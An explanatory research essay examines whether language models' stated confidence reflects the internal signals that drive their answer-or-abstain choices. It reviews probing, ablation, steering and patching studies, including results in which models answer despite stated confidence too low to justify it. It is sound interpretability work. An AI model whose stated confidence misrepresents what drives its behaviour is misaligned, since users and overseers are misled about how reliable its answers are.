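# Whether an AI system's stated quantities can be decoupled from the internal quantities that drive its behaviour

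## Stated numbers, internal numbers and the tests that separate them

A trained neural network can state a number on request, such as how confident it is in an answer, how likely an event is, how much worse one error is than another, or how long a task took. The stated number may depend on different parts of the network's internal state than its choices do, although researchers and people who build software on language models often assume that it reflects something inside the network that also drives those choices. Outputs alone are rarely enough to determine whether this assumption holds.

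*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares several ways of measuring confidence in five small language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, using factual and mathematical questions. One prompt asked the models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Another prompt let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. At 90% confidence, answering earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points on average, so passing makes sense only when confidence is below two thirds. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

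A model can also answer when its stated confidence is too low to justify answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 on a similar choice and varied the penalty λ for a wrong answer. At confidence c, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so a model should answer only if c ≥ λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano stated a mean confidence of 51% under penalties of 10 or more, but still answered most of the time. Its decisions matched the rule for its stated confidence on only 19% of questions.

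### The quantities and where they sit

The *stated quantity* is the number or graded category that a system gives when asked, for example "80% confident". An *internal quantity* is a variable that the network's activations encode, whether or not the network uses it. It is also a *behaviour-driving quantity* if changing it alters the system's predictions or choices. A *readout* is a mapping from activations to an output. A network has more than one readout, and the one that produces the digits of a stated confidence may differ from the one that produces the output "pass". *Decoupling* means that the stated quantity and the behaviour-driving quantity can change separately.

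Activations are the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a long vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Information passes only from earlier positions to later ones. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) relied on this one-way flow in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* The activations at the line break after an answer cannot depend on a request for a confidence rating that comes later in the prompt, so any confidence signal there must have arisen without the request.

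Researchers can measure a model's confidence in two ways. *Verbal confidence* is what the model states in words or digits. Researchers compute *log-probability confidence* from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, without asking the model about itself. We can't assume in advance that either measure is the quantity that drives the model's choices.

### Four ways a report can relate to behaviour

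Write q for the behaviour-driving quantity. A stated number can stand in four relations to it.

- The report reads q itself. A network whose q is 0.8 states 80%, and its choices are those that suit 0.8.
- The report reads q through a distorting scale. Every q between 0.4 and 0.99 might come out as a figure between 90 and 100, if figures of that size are common in the text on which the network trained. The order survives, at least roughly, while the numbers mislead.
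- The report reads a partly different quantity, such as q plus a signal that choices ignore.
- No relevant internal quantity exists, and the report is a learned guess. Training has taught the network which numbers tend to follow such questions, and its choices come from something else, perhaps a plain habit of answering.

The Qwen2.5 result does not fit an undistorted reading of q, unless the models failed to apply the scoring rule. A distorted scale could explain why the models passed, but they should still have passed less often when they stated higher numbers. Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.07 between the stated number and the decision to answer. This is evidence against a distorted scale but does not rule it out, because the crowding of replies near 100 may have destroyed any order.

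Wang and colleagues' results look different. A distorted scale could explain why models keep answering under a penalty of 100 only if their internal confidence exceeded 99% on questions that they mostly get wrong. Abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose from 0 to 100, which suggests that the decision depended little on the penalty. If so, the fault may lie in the rule that turns confidence into action, and q can't be inferred from the choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability may fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does.

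### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a confidence score. *Calibration* is how closely probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence should be right. It is usually summarised by expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. *Discrimination* is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

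A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues found something close to this on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Recalibrated verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But sampled agreement had twice the *resolution*, a measure of how far accuracy varies from bin to bin, and a better Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities (0.147 against 0.171). Verbal confidence had a low calibration error mostly because it stayed near the average.

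The distinction between calibration and discrimination helps to tell the four relations apart. Rescaling that preserves order changes calibration but not AUROC, so a distorting scale makes a report less calibrated but no worse at discriminating, unless rounding creates many ties. An outsider can then correct the numbers with a conversion table. If the stated number discriminates poorly while another signal from the same network discriminates well, a conversion table won't help, and a mixed report or a learned guess becomes more likely. Neither measure involves the model's choices, so a report can be well calibrated and still have no connection with what the network does.

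### A network with two signals

Correlation cannot settle whether a system's stated quantity is the one that drives its behaviour. Suppose a network holds two independent signals, u and v, with the same variance. It answers only when u is above zero, but it reports u + v. The covariance of u with u + v is the variance of u, and the standard deviation of u + v is √2 times that of u, so the report correlates with u at 1/√2, or about 0.71. If both signals follow a bell curve, u and the report fall on the same side of their averages three times out of four. An observer who saw only the outputs could reasonably take the report for a slightly noisy account of what drives the choice to answer.

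Now change the internal state directly.

| Change to (u, v) | Change in the report, u + v | Change in the behaviour-driving quantity, u |
|---|---|---|
| (0, +1) | +1 | 0 |
| (+1, −1) | 0 | +1 |
| (+1, +1) | +2 | +1 |

Adding to v changes the report but not the behaviour. Moving along (1, −1) changes the behaviour but not the report, because the two changes cancel in the sum. Such a pair of interventions is called a *double dissociation*, a term from the study of brain damage, and it shows directly that the report and the behaviour can vary independently.

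The direction (1, 1), in the bottom row of the table, is the one a researcher would find by comparing states with high and low reports. Pushing along it also changes behaviour, but this doesn't show that the report and behaviour depend on the same internal quantity, because the quantities they depend on only overlap. A higher correlation wouldn't show it either. If v had a third of u's standard deviation, the report and u would correlate at 0.95, and the interventions that change only the report or only behaviour would both still work.

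A single quantity q can also imitate a double dissociation if its two readouts saturate at different values. Suppose the stated number stays at 95 once q exceeds 0.7, while the choice between answering and passing flips at 0.8. Raising q from 0.75 to 0.85 then changes the choice but not the number, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 changes the number but not the choice. A convincing double dissociation therefore requires both interventions on the same items, in a range where each output can still change. The intervention's location in the network also matters, because a push toward the token "95" just before the output will change the stated number in any network and so gives no evidence about the number's source.

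### What a probe can show

In a real network nobody knows in advance where u and v are. Researchers usually start by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts some quantity from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant. If it predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about the quantity in an easily accessible form.

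Training a probe does not change the network or take into account how the network uses the information. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) calls this disconnect a main limitation. In the two-signal network, a probe for v would succeed completely even though v has no effect on any choice. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode elapsed time from a mouse's cortex, because the mouse may not use the information they decode.

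A powerful probe can learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which it could do only by memorising each word's label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's near-perfect score on parts of speech is therefore very weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and ranking layers by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes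 on its second, but less selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of control tasks. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the ideal way to solve the task is pure memorisation, and the task does not resemble language. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline. However, they suit properties of single words better than properties of whole questions, such as confidence.

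For confidence, two other baselines are more useful. One is to train the probe on a network with random weights. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal from such networks, since even random layers pass on information about the input. The other is to leave the network out and predict from the words of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had produced any answer, whether its sampled answers would disagree. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, the probe at the first informative layer did no better than a classifier that used only word frequencies in the prompt. Such a probe may have detected that a question is about an obscure person, which is correlated with uncertainty even if the network has not yet computed any.

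Even when a network has truly encoded a piece of information, it may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with up to about 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did almost equally well on networks whose training sentences had varied in tense. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When one network started with random vectors instead, its probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%, still above chance.

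### Removing, adding and replacing

To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity inside the network and see how the output changes. The simplest change is *ablation*, or removal. If the output gets worse, the network needed something the ablation removed, though that may not have been the quantity itself.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this to BERT, Google's language model of 2018. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect a grammatical property, then deleted from BERT's activations the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common class, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could detect where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information left BERT's word prediction accuracy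 unchanged at 94%. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information reduced it to 12%. Across the six properties, they found no relation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much deleting it reduced word prediction accuracy.

Removal experiments also need a control, because deleting many directions damages a network whatever they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore deleted equal numbers of random directions for comparison. For part of speech, the random deletions lowered word prediction accuracy to 56%, well above the 12% left by the targeted ones, and the team concluded that the specific information mattered. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, could not reproduce that margin, and found that random deletions did more harm than targeted ones. They then used a gentler method that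 removes one direction per class, 45 instead of several hundred. Accuracy fell to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%. So BERT does use part of speech, but much less than the original figure suggested.

A null result from ablation is weaker evidence than it seems, because linear deletion doesn't remove nonlinearly encoded information and other components sometimes compensate for the one removed.

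*Activation steering* adds a vector to the activations while the network runs. The vector is usually the average activation over trials where the quantity is high minus the average over trials where it is low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, built such a vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials, scaled it to 3% of the typical length of the residual stream, and added it at varying strengths. When the output shifts gradually with the vector's strength and reverses with its sign, something along that vector is sufficient to shift the output. That something may not be the quantity itself, because the vector contains every average difference between the two groups, including any difference in topic difficulty or question length. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used only trials that the model had answered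 correctly and balanced the chosen options, which rules out some alternative explanations but not all.

*Activation patching* replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. For example, a researcher can save the activations at one layer and token position while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then insert them while it processes "The Colosseum is in". If the output becomes "Paris", those activations carry enough information to decide the city. When the quantity being tested is graded, like confidence, the inserted activations may also carry the content of the question they came from. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues controlled for this by also swapping activations between trials of equal confidence. These swaps bring in just as much foreign content, so any additional shift after a swap between trials of unequal confidence must come from confidence or from something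 that varies with it.

All of these methods can establish that a quantity drives behaviour. To test for decoupling, an experiment has to record both the stated number and the choice under the same intervention. If steering raises a model's stated confidence, researchers can't tell whether its behaviour also changed unless they measure its choices too.

### Interventions that mislead

The move along (1, −1) in the two-signal network changes only one direction in the state. Such interventions are the most precise but also the easiest to misread. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows the problem in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum weighted by (0, 2, 1), which equals x. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first is disconnected from it, and the second is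 connected but dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in the state from x = 5, but only along the direction that mixes the first and second units equally. The original states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The patch adds half of the first unit's difference to each of these two units, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output matches the one for x = 5 only because variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, has switched on a path through the second unit that the network never otherwise uses. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along the patched direction.

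Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, on sentences where it must choose between two names. Patching a direction found by optimisation inside one layer component reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. Patching the entire component, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference. The effect fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that had no connection to the output. If the direction carried the effect by itself, removing that part should not have weakened it.

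*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses the comparison with whole-state patching as a general check on learned directions. The check needs care, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues validated by other means also had a larger effect than whole-state patching (141% against 124%). A reply by Wu and others also disputes that an effect through a dormant path is an illusion, arguing that such effects can still be meaningful.

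The wider cause is that interventions create states that the network never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural states that fill a disc of radius r. If a researcher combines the horizontal coordinate of one point on the rim with the vertical coordinate of another, the result can lie 1.41r from the centre. The paper also reports measurements of such departures for several common methods. Some are harmless because they lie in directions that do not affect later layers, while others activate pathways that are normally inactive.

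How often this happens in practice is still uncertain. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden paths in four language models so that they would know which interventions succeeded for the wrong reason. Measuring how far the altered state lay from natural ones did little to identify these interventions. On one task it was worse than guessing, because the misleading interventions tended to stay closer to natural states. Directions found by optimisation were especially likely to exploit the planted paths. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units outside their normal range. In an unmodified Qwen2.5 model, Liu and Chen barred the search from the direction that carried the real signal. The search still found apparent successes on a grammar task, and about 30% of these relied on abnormal activity. These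 rates are lower bounds, because the test does not reliably catch paths in which every unit stays in its normal range.

In tests of decoupling, a simple difference of averages therefore deserves more trust than a direction optimised to change one output and spare the other, because the optimisation targets the result the researcher hopes to find. It also helps to check whether the same combination of internal values occurs in natural trials. In the two-signal network, states with high u and low v are common, so moving along (1, −1) produces nothing unusual. If u and v nearly always rose and fell together, the same move would put the network in a state it rarely reaches on its own.

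### Measurement error

Noise produces the opposite mistake, in which one quantity looks like two. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from the thing it measures. If two measures have independent errors, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, they correlate at √0.3, or about 0.55, even when they measure exactly the same quantity. A correlation of 0.55 between verbal confidence and a probe's output would then be the maximum possible. Without reliability estimates, a moderate correlation is equally consistent with the two measuring the same quantity or different ones.

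Regression does not solve this. Suppose behaviour follows q exactly and a researcher predicts it from the same two noisy measures. The better measure gets a standardised coefficient of 0.55 and the worse one 0.40, and adding the worse measure raises the explained variance from 60% to 71%. Each measure improves the prediction because it averages out some of the other's noise, even though both measure only q. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that verbal and log-probability confidence each contributed to predicting when a model abstains. That result by itself is compatible with a single internal confidence.

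Asking a model the same question in different words, or several times with random sampling, gives an estimate of how reliable its answers are. The confidence values that Ghosh and colleagues obtained with three question formats correlated at 0.25 at best. Either verbal confidence in those models is very unreliable or the formats measure different things, and the distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to use the numbers. Independent noise can shrink a correlation toward zero but cannot make it negative, so the small negative correlation between stated number and decision (−0.07) needs another explanation. It could come from mixing models and question sets with different averages.

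*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests two accounts of verbal confidence. In the first, verbal confidence is a noisy reading of a signal about correctness. In the second, it is the sum of that signal and another, unrelated to correctness, that reflects readiness to stand by the answer. Kumaran removes from verbal confidence everything that log-probability confidence can predict. If the first account is right, the remainder should be noise and predict nothing. If the second is right, the remainder should predict whether the model later withdraws its answer, but not whether the answer is correct. The results fit the second account.

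The test depends on where the noise arises. If the noise enters before the decision branches off, the report and the decision share it. The remainder will then predict the decision in the first account too, which makes the two accounts hard to tell apart. In both accounts, the model decides by applying a threshold to the same value it reports. Both concern whether stated confidence tracks the truth, but a report can track the truth less closely and still be tied to behaviour.

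Noise also distorts *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through a measured intermediate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used it to test whether steering changes abstention by shifting the model's confidence or by altering the rule the model applies to confidence. Suppose the whole effect runs through confidence, steering causes half the variance in confidence, and the measure of confidence has a reliability of 0.5. The estimate will then show only a third of the effect passing through confidence and the other two thirds taking a direct path that does not exist. Mediation analysis can also overestimate the intermediate's share, which happens when the intermediate is too similar to the outcome. For example, the probability that a model gives to the option "abstain" is almost the choice itself, so the effect of nearly any cause of abstention will seem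 to pass through it.

Direct interventions suffer less from this problem. The experimenter sets the size of the intervention, and random error in the stated number averages out over many trials. Noise therefore makes the estimate of the mean change less certain but does not shrink the change itself. If an intervention shifts choices while the average report stays the same, noise in the reports can't easily explain the difference, provided that the report could have changed.

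## Confidence and the decision to answer or abstain

A model that is allowed to decline a question has to act on something like confidence, and researchers can compare its choice with the confidence it states. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues made this comparison in a four-phase experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Alibaba's Qwen 80B. They also tried Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

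The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The team gave each question four options, one of them right. They used 1,000 questions for the experiment and another 1,000 to calibrate the models' probabilities.

### Phase 1: confidence before abstaining is possible

In phase 1 the models had to pick one of the four options. The team computed log-probability confidence from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 4 when the model answered. Such raw probabilities are usually far too extreme, so the team used temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The best constant for GPT-4o was 4.1. With only two options, a lead of 4.1 in the raw scores would mean a probability of 98% before scaling and 73% after.

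The team measured verbal confidence in a separate run, in which they showed each model the question, the options and its own answer. The model then picked one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points.

Neither prompt mentioned abstaining. When a model can abstain, any probability it gives to "abstain" reduces the probability left for the real answers, so low confidence may simply reflect the decision to abstain. Confidence from phase 1 does not have this problem.

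### Phase 2: a model of abstention

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer and told the models to abstain if they saw no clearly correct one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer everything and 69.1% on the questions it now chose to answer. Assuming its answers were otherwise unchanged, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined, so it was not very good at declining the ones it would have got wrong.

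The team then modelled the choice with a logistic regression:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty.

Confidence is the log-probability confidence from phase 1. Difficulty is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled, that got the question right, so a high score means an easy question. For GPT-4o, with confidence as the only predictor, the coefficient on confidence (b₁) was −4.87. When the chance of abstaining is near 50%, a ten-percentage-point increase in confidence lowers it by about 12 percentage points.

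The 50% point is the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and abstain. The paper reports about 77% for GPT-4o, but its published coefficients give two different values. The regression on confidence alone has an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of 4.871, which gives 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%. The regression with all the predictors gives about 77% when the other predictors are at their averages. A value of roughly 70% would fit GPT-4o's overall rates better than either, because its calibrated confidence should average close to its accuracy of 63.7% and it abstained on slightly more than half of the questions. The slope is similar in both regressions and doesn't depend on which value is right. The other models' 50% points were 38% for Gemma, 67.5% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek.

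Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstention much better than difficulty did. On a pseudo-R² scale, where 0 means no better than assuming a constant abstention rate, confidence alone scored 0.106 and difficulty 0.019. A measure of how easily a Wikipedia search could find relevant text scored 0.005, and ten summary measures of the question's wording and topic together scored 0.017. This counts against the idea that GPT-4o abstains mainly in response to certain kinds of question. However, difficulty had a clear effect of its own in Gemma, and confidence alone leaves most of the variation in GPT-4o's choices unexplained.

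### Phase 3: steering Gemma

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could reach. They computed a margin for each trial in phase 2:

margin = confidence in the best real option − confidence in abstaining.

The team built the steering vector from activations at the last token of the prompt in 25 high-confidence trials, which had large margins, and 25 low-confidence trials, which had small margins. They then ran Gemma on 500 other questions, adding or subtracting the vector at the last prompt token.

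Averaged over layers 30 to 40, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly toward low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence. Without steering, it abstained on about 28%. From the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence one, the number of questions Gemma answered nearly tripled, but its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Whatever the vector changes, it strongly affects whether Gemma answers and is only weakly related to whether the answer is right.

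In their mediation analysis, the team attributed 67% of the effect of steering to a shift in confidence, 26% to a change in the decision rule, and the rest to neither. They concluded that steering acts mostly on confidence and leaves the decision rule largely unchanged.

### The circularity objection

The vector does not isolate confidence in the answer. In the large-margin group, average confidence was 0.64 in the answer and 0.12 in abstaining. In the small-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The margins therefore differ by 0.50, and 0.15 of that, or 30%, comes from the difference in confidence in abstaining.

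The problem goes further than that 30%. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. The margin therefore measures how far Gemma was from abstaining, and in the small-margin trials, where it averaged 0.02, Gemma was close to abstaining. A vector that runs from "about to abstain" to "far from abstaining" would change the abstention rate even if Gemma had no separate representation of confidence.

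The same problem affects the mediation analysis. It measured confidence as the change in the margin from the unsteered run, and the sign of the margin is the choice. If the regression had also included each question's unsteered margin, the two together would have determined the choice. The 67% share is therefore very weak evidence about how the steering worked. The team repeated the analysis with question difficulty as a control and got 71%, but this doesn't remove the overlap between the mediator and the outcome.

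Some features of the design limit the objection. All 50 trials ended in a real answer, and the chosen digits were balanced, so the vector is not simply the difference between producing a 5 and producing another digit. The effect was also largest at layer 31, about halfway through the network. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues argue that a steering vector should come from the same context in which it is applied. The drawback, which they found in their phase 4 analysis of GPT-4o, is that confidence measured when the model can abstain already reflects its decision.

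The later study by Kumaran avoids most of the circularity. Kumaran took activations from Gemma 4 31B just after it answered, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. He made one vector by contrasting the 100 trials with the highest verbal confidence with the 100 with the lowest, and a second by doing the same for log-probability confidence. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers. He then removed from each vector the part it shared with the other, and steered with each remainder when the model later decided whether to commit to its answer. Both remainders changed the abstention rate. Steering toward low verbal confidence clearly raised abstention, and steering toward high verbal confidence lowered it less, perhaps because the unsteered rate was only about 15%.

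So a direction defined without reference to abstaining can still drive abstention, at least in Gemma 4. This supports the causal claim of phase 3, but not the size of the effect, which was measured with the less specific vector. It is still unclear what the direction represents, because trials with high and low verbal confidence also differ in how inclined the model is to keep its answer. A probe on the same activations predicted the later decision to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94.

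### Phase 4: thresholds set by instruction

In Phase 4, the models were instead prompted to judge their confidence silently, answer if it was above a threshold T, and otherwise give the response that meant asking for help. T ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, on the same 1,000 questions.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would answer whenever its confidence C was above T. The fitted rule for GPT-4o was different. It was equally likely to answer and abstain when

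T = 1.80 × C − 97.6, with both in per cent.

At 80% confidence this gives a threshold of 46%, and at 90% it gives 64%. The scale of 1.80 means that 10 more points of confidence offset 18 more points of threshold. GPT-4o was also more cautious than the instruction required. On the fitted curve, at 80% confidence, it abstains about 75% of the time when the threshold is 80%, and about 18% of the time even when the threshold is zero.

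Kumaran, Daw and colleagues take GPT-4o's scale of 1.80 to mean that it gives its own confidence nearly twice the weight of the instructed threshold. But C is an outside estimate, fitted to accuracy by temperature scaling. If the model's internal confidence is more spread out than C, so that a C of 80% corresponds to an internal 46%, the model could be following the instruction and still show this scale. Behaviour alone can't show whether the model has an unusual rule or an unusual internal scale. Also, the threshold is known exactly but C is measured with error, which lowers the estimated scale and may account for part of Gemma's low value of 0.66.

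DeepSeek's scale of 1.05 looks almost ideal, but its choices responded only weakly to the threshold. At 80% confidence, its fitted curve gives about 34% abstention at a threshold of 50% and only about 65% at a threshold of 100%. Qwen's scale was 1.49. Gemma hardly reacted to the original prompt, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced 100% abstention at the highest threshold. Gemma's result therefore shows that it can follow a threshold with a suitable prompt, but is a poor guide to how it responds to thresholds in general.

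Phase 4 also helps interpret Wang and colleagues' finding that abstention barely changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Models may be able to apply a confidence threshold they are given but fail to work one out from a penalty. The two studies used different models and questions, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Two measures that both predict abstention

Most of these analyses used log-probability confidence, but Kumaran, Daw and colleagues then added verbal confidence. The two measures correlated only moderately, and verbal confidence was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Even so, each improved the prediction of abstention after controlling for the other, for difficulty, and for the measures of wording and retrieval.

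| Model | AUROC for correctness, log-probability | AUROC for correctness, verbal | Correlation between the two | Gain in pseudo-R² from adding verbal | Gain in pseudo-R² from adding log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

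The gains are for phase 2. The pattern was the same in phase 4, except in DeepSeek, where verbal confidence added almost nothing (0.002). Verbal confidence still contributed after it was recalibrated to match accuracy.

The best linear probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer had an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.39 for verbal confidence and 0.58 for log-probability confidence. The activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in verbal confidence than log-probability confidence did, and 45 points more of the variance in log-probability confidence than verbal confidence did. Adding the other confidence measure to the activations improved neither prediction by more than 0.3 points. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the probes predicted neither measure.

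The same activations predicted abstention in phase 2 better than the two measures did. After the team removed everything the measures could predict, the remaining signal had an AUROC of 0.77, which fell to 0.75 when they also controlled for the full set of option probabilities. The team doesn't know what this extra information is.

### One quantity or several

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that the network represents confidence internally with at least two components. Log-probability confidence mainly reflects one, verbal confidence mainly reflects another, and abstention depends on both. A simpler account is that the network has a single internal confidence signal, and that log-probability and verbal confidence are both noisy measures of it.

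Several of the results fit either account. If there is only a single quantity, measurement error alone could explain why each measure improves the prediction of abstention. Activations that held that quantity would also predict abstention better than two noisy measures of it.

The probe results are more informative. If both measures reflect a single quantity with independent errors, and a probe can read the quantity but not the errors, then the probes' R² values are lower limits on the measures' reliabilities. The measures should therefore correlate at no less than √(0.39 × 0.58), or 0.48, but in Gemma they correlate at 0.37. The single-quantity account also predicts that the activations would explain some variance in each measure that the other measure does not. At these R² values, that would be at most about 16 and 35 percentage points, but the observed shares are 27 and 45 points.

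This is evidence against one quantity with random error, but it depends on the doubtful assumption that a probe can't read the errors. Gemma's answers are deterministic, so an "error" in its log-probability confidence has a cause in the network. For example, a preference for the first option would distort this confidence, and a probe could learn to detect that preference. The activations still seem to hold at least two separable signals related to confidence, though one could be a bias of this kind.

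Kumaran also examined the part of verbal confidence that log-probability confidence can't predict. It predicted later abstention in all eight combinations of four models and two question sets, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). In the reverse analysis, the part of log-probability confidence left after accounting for verbal confidence predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

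That asymmetry is hard to explain with one quantity. If both measures were noisy readings of a single signal that tracks correctness, removing one from the other would leave some of the signal behind, because a noisy measure can't remove all of it. The remainder of verbal confidence should then predict correctness at least slightly, but in several of the combinations a higher remainder went with lower accuracy.

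In that study, the prompts for verbal confidence and for the commit-or-abstain decision both began by showing the model its previous answer, in nearly the same words. Any reaction to this format would affect both responses and make verbal confidence look closer to the decision than it is. The four-phase study is less exposed to this problem because phase 2 offered abstaining as a fifth option and did not show an earlier answer. Verbal confidence still made its own contribution there. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, raise the wider issue that comparisons of verbal and token-probability confidence are sensitive to the measurement protocol. This is a reason to vary the prompts before treating a difference between the two as a fact about the network.

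The steering directions give mixed evidence on whether verbal confidence and log-probability are separate signals. In Gemma 4, the two directions were different enough to separate, and steering along either one alone affected abstention. In Gemma 3, the model with the probe results, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 just after the answer, and Kumaran did not try to separate them. Most of what distinguishes high from low confidence at that position is therefore common to both measures, even though the measures correlate at only 0.37. How separate the signals are may depend on the model and the position in the text.

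These results make it unlikely that the models rely on a single noisy estimate of correctness, at least for the models tested. The part of verbal confidence that log-probabilities don't capture is related to what the model does next, but hardly at all to whether it is right. We would expect nearly the opposite if stated confidence mixed the quantity that drives behaviour with a signal that choices ignore. A user who reads "90% confident" as the probability that an answer is correct will often be misled. The figure is more informative about whether the model will stand by its answer.

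### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, model this kind of difference in people choosing between two options, such as whether a pattern is moving left or right. A person's decision variable, X_act, is a noisy reading of the evidence, and the person chooses "right" if it is above zero. Confidence is the probability that the choice was correct, and it depends on a confidence variable, X_conf.

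In a *first-order* account, X_conf and X_act are the same. If the evidence averages +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with a standard deviation of 1, confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X_act|)). An X_act of 0.05 gives 52% confidence, and an X_act of 1 gives 88%. Confidence cannot fall below 50%, because a person whose evidence favoured the other option would have chosen it. People who realise at once that they have pressed the wrong button must therefore be using some other information.

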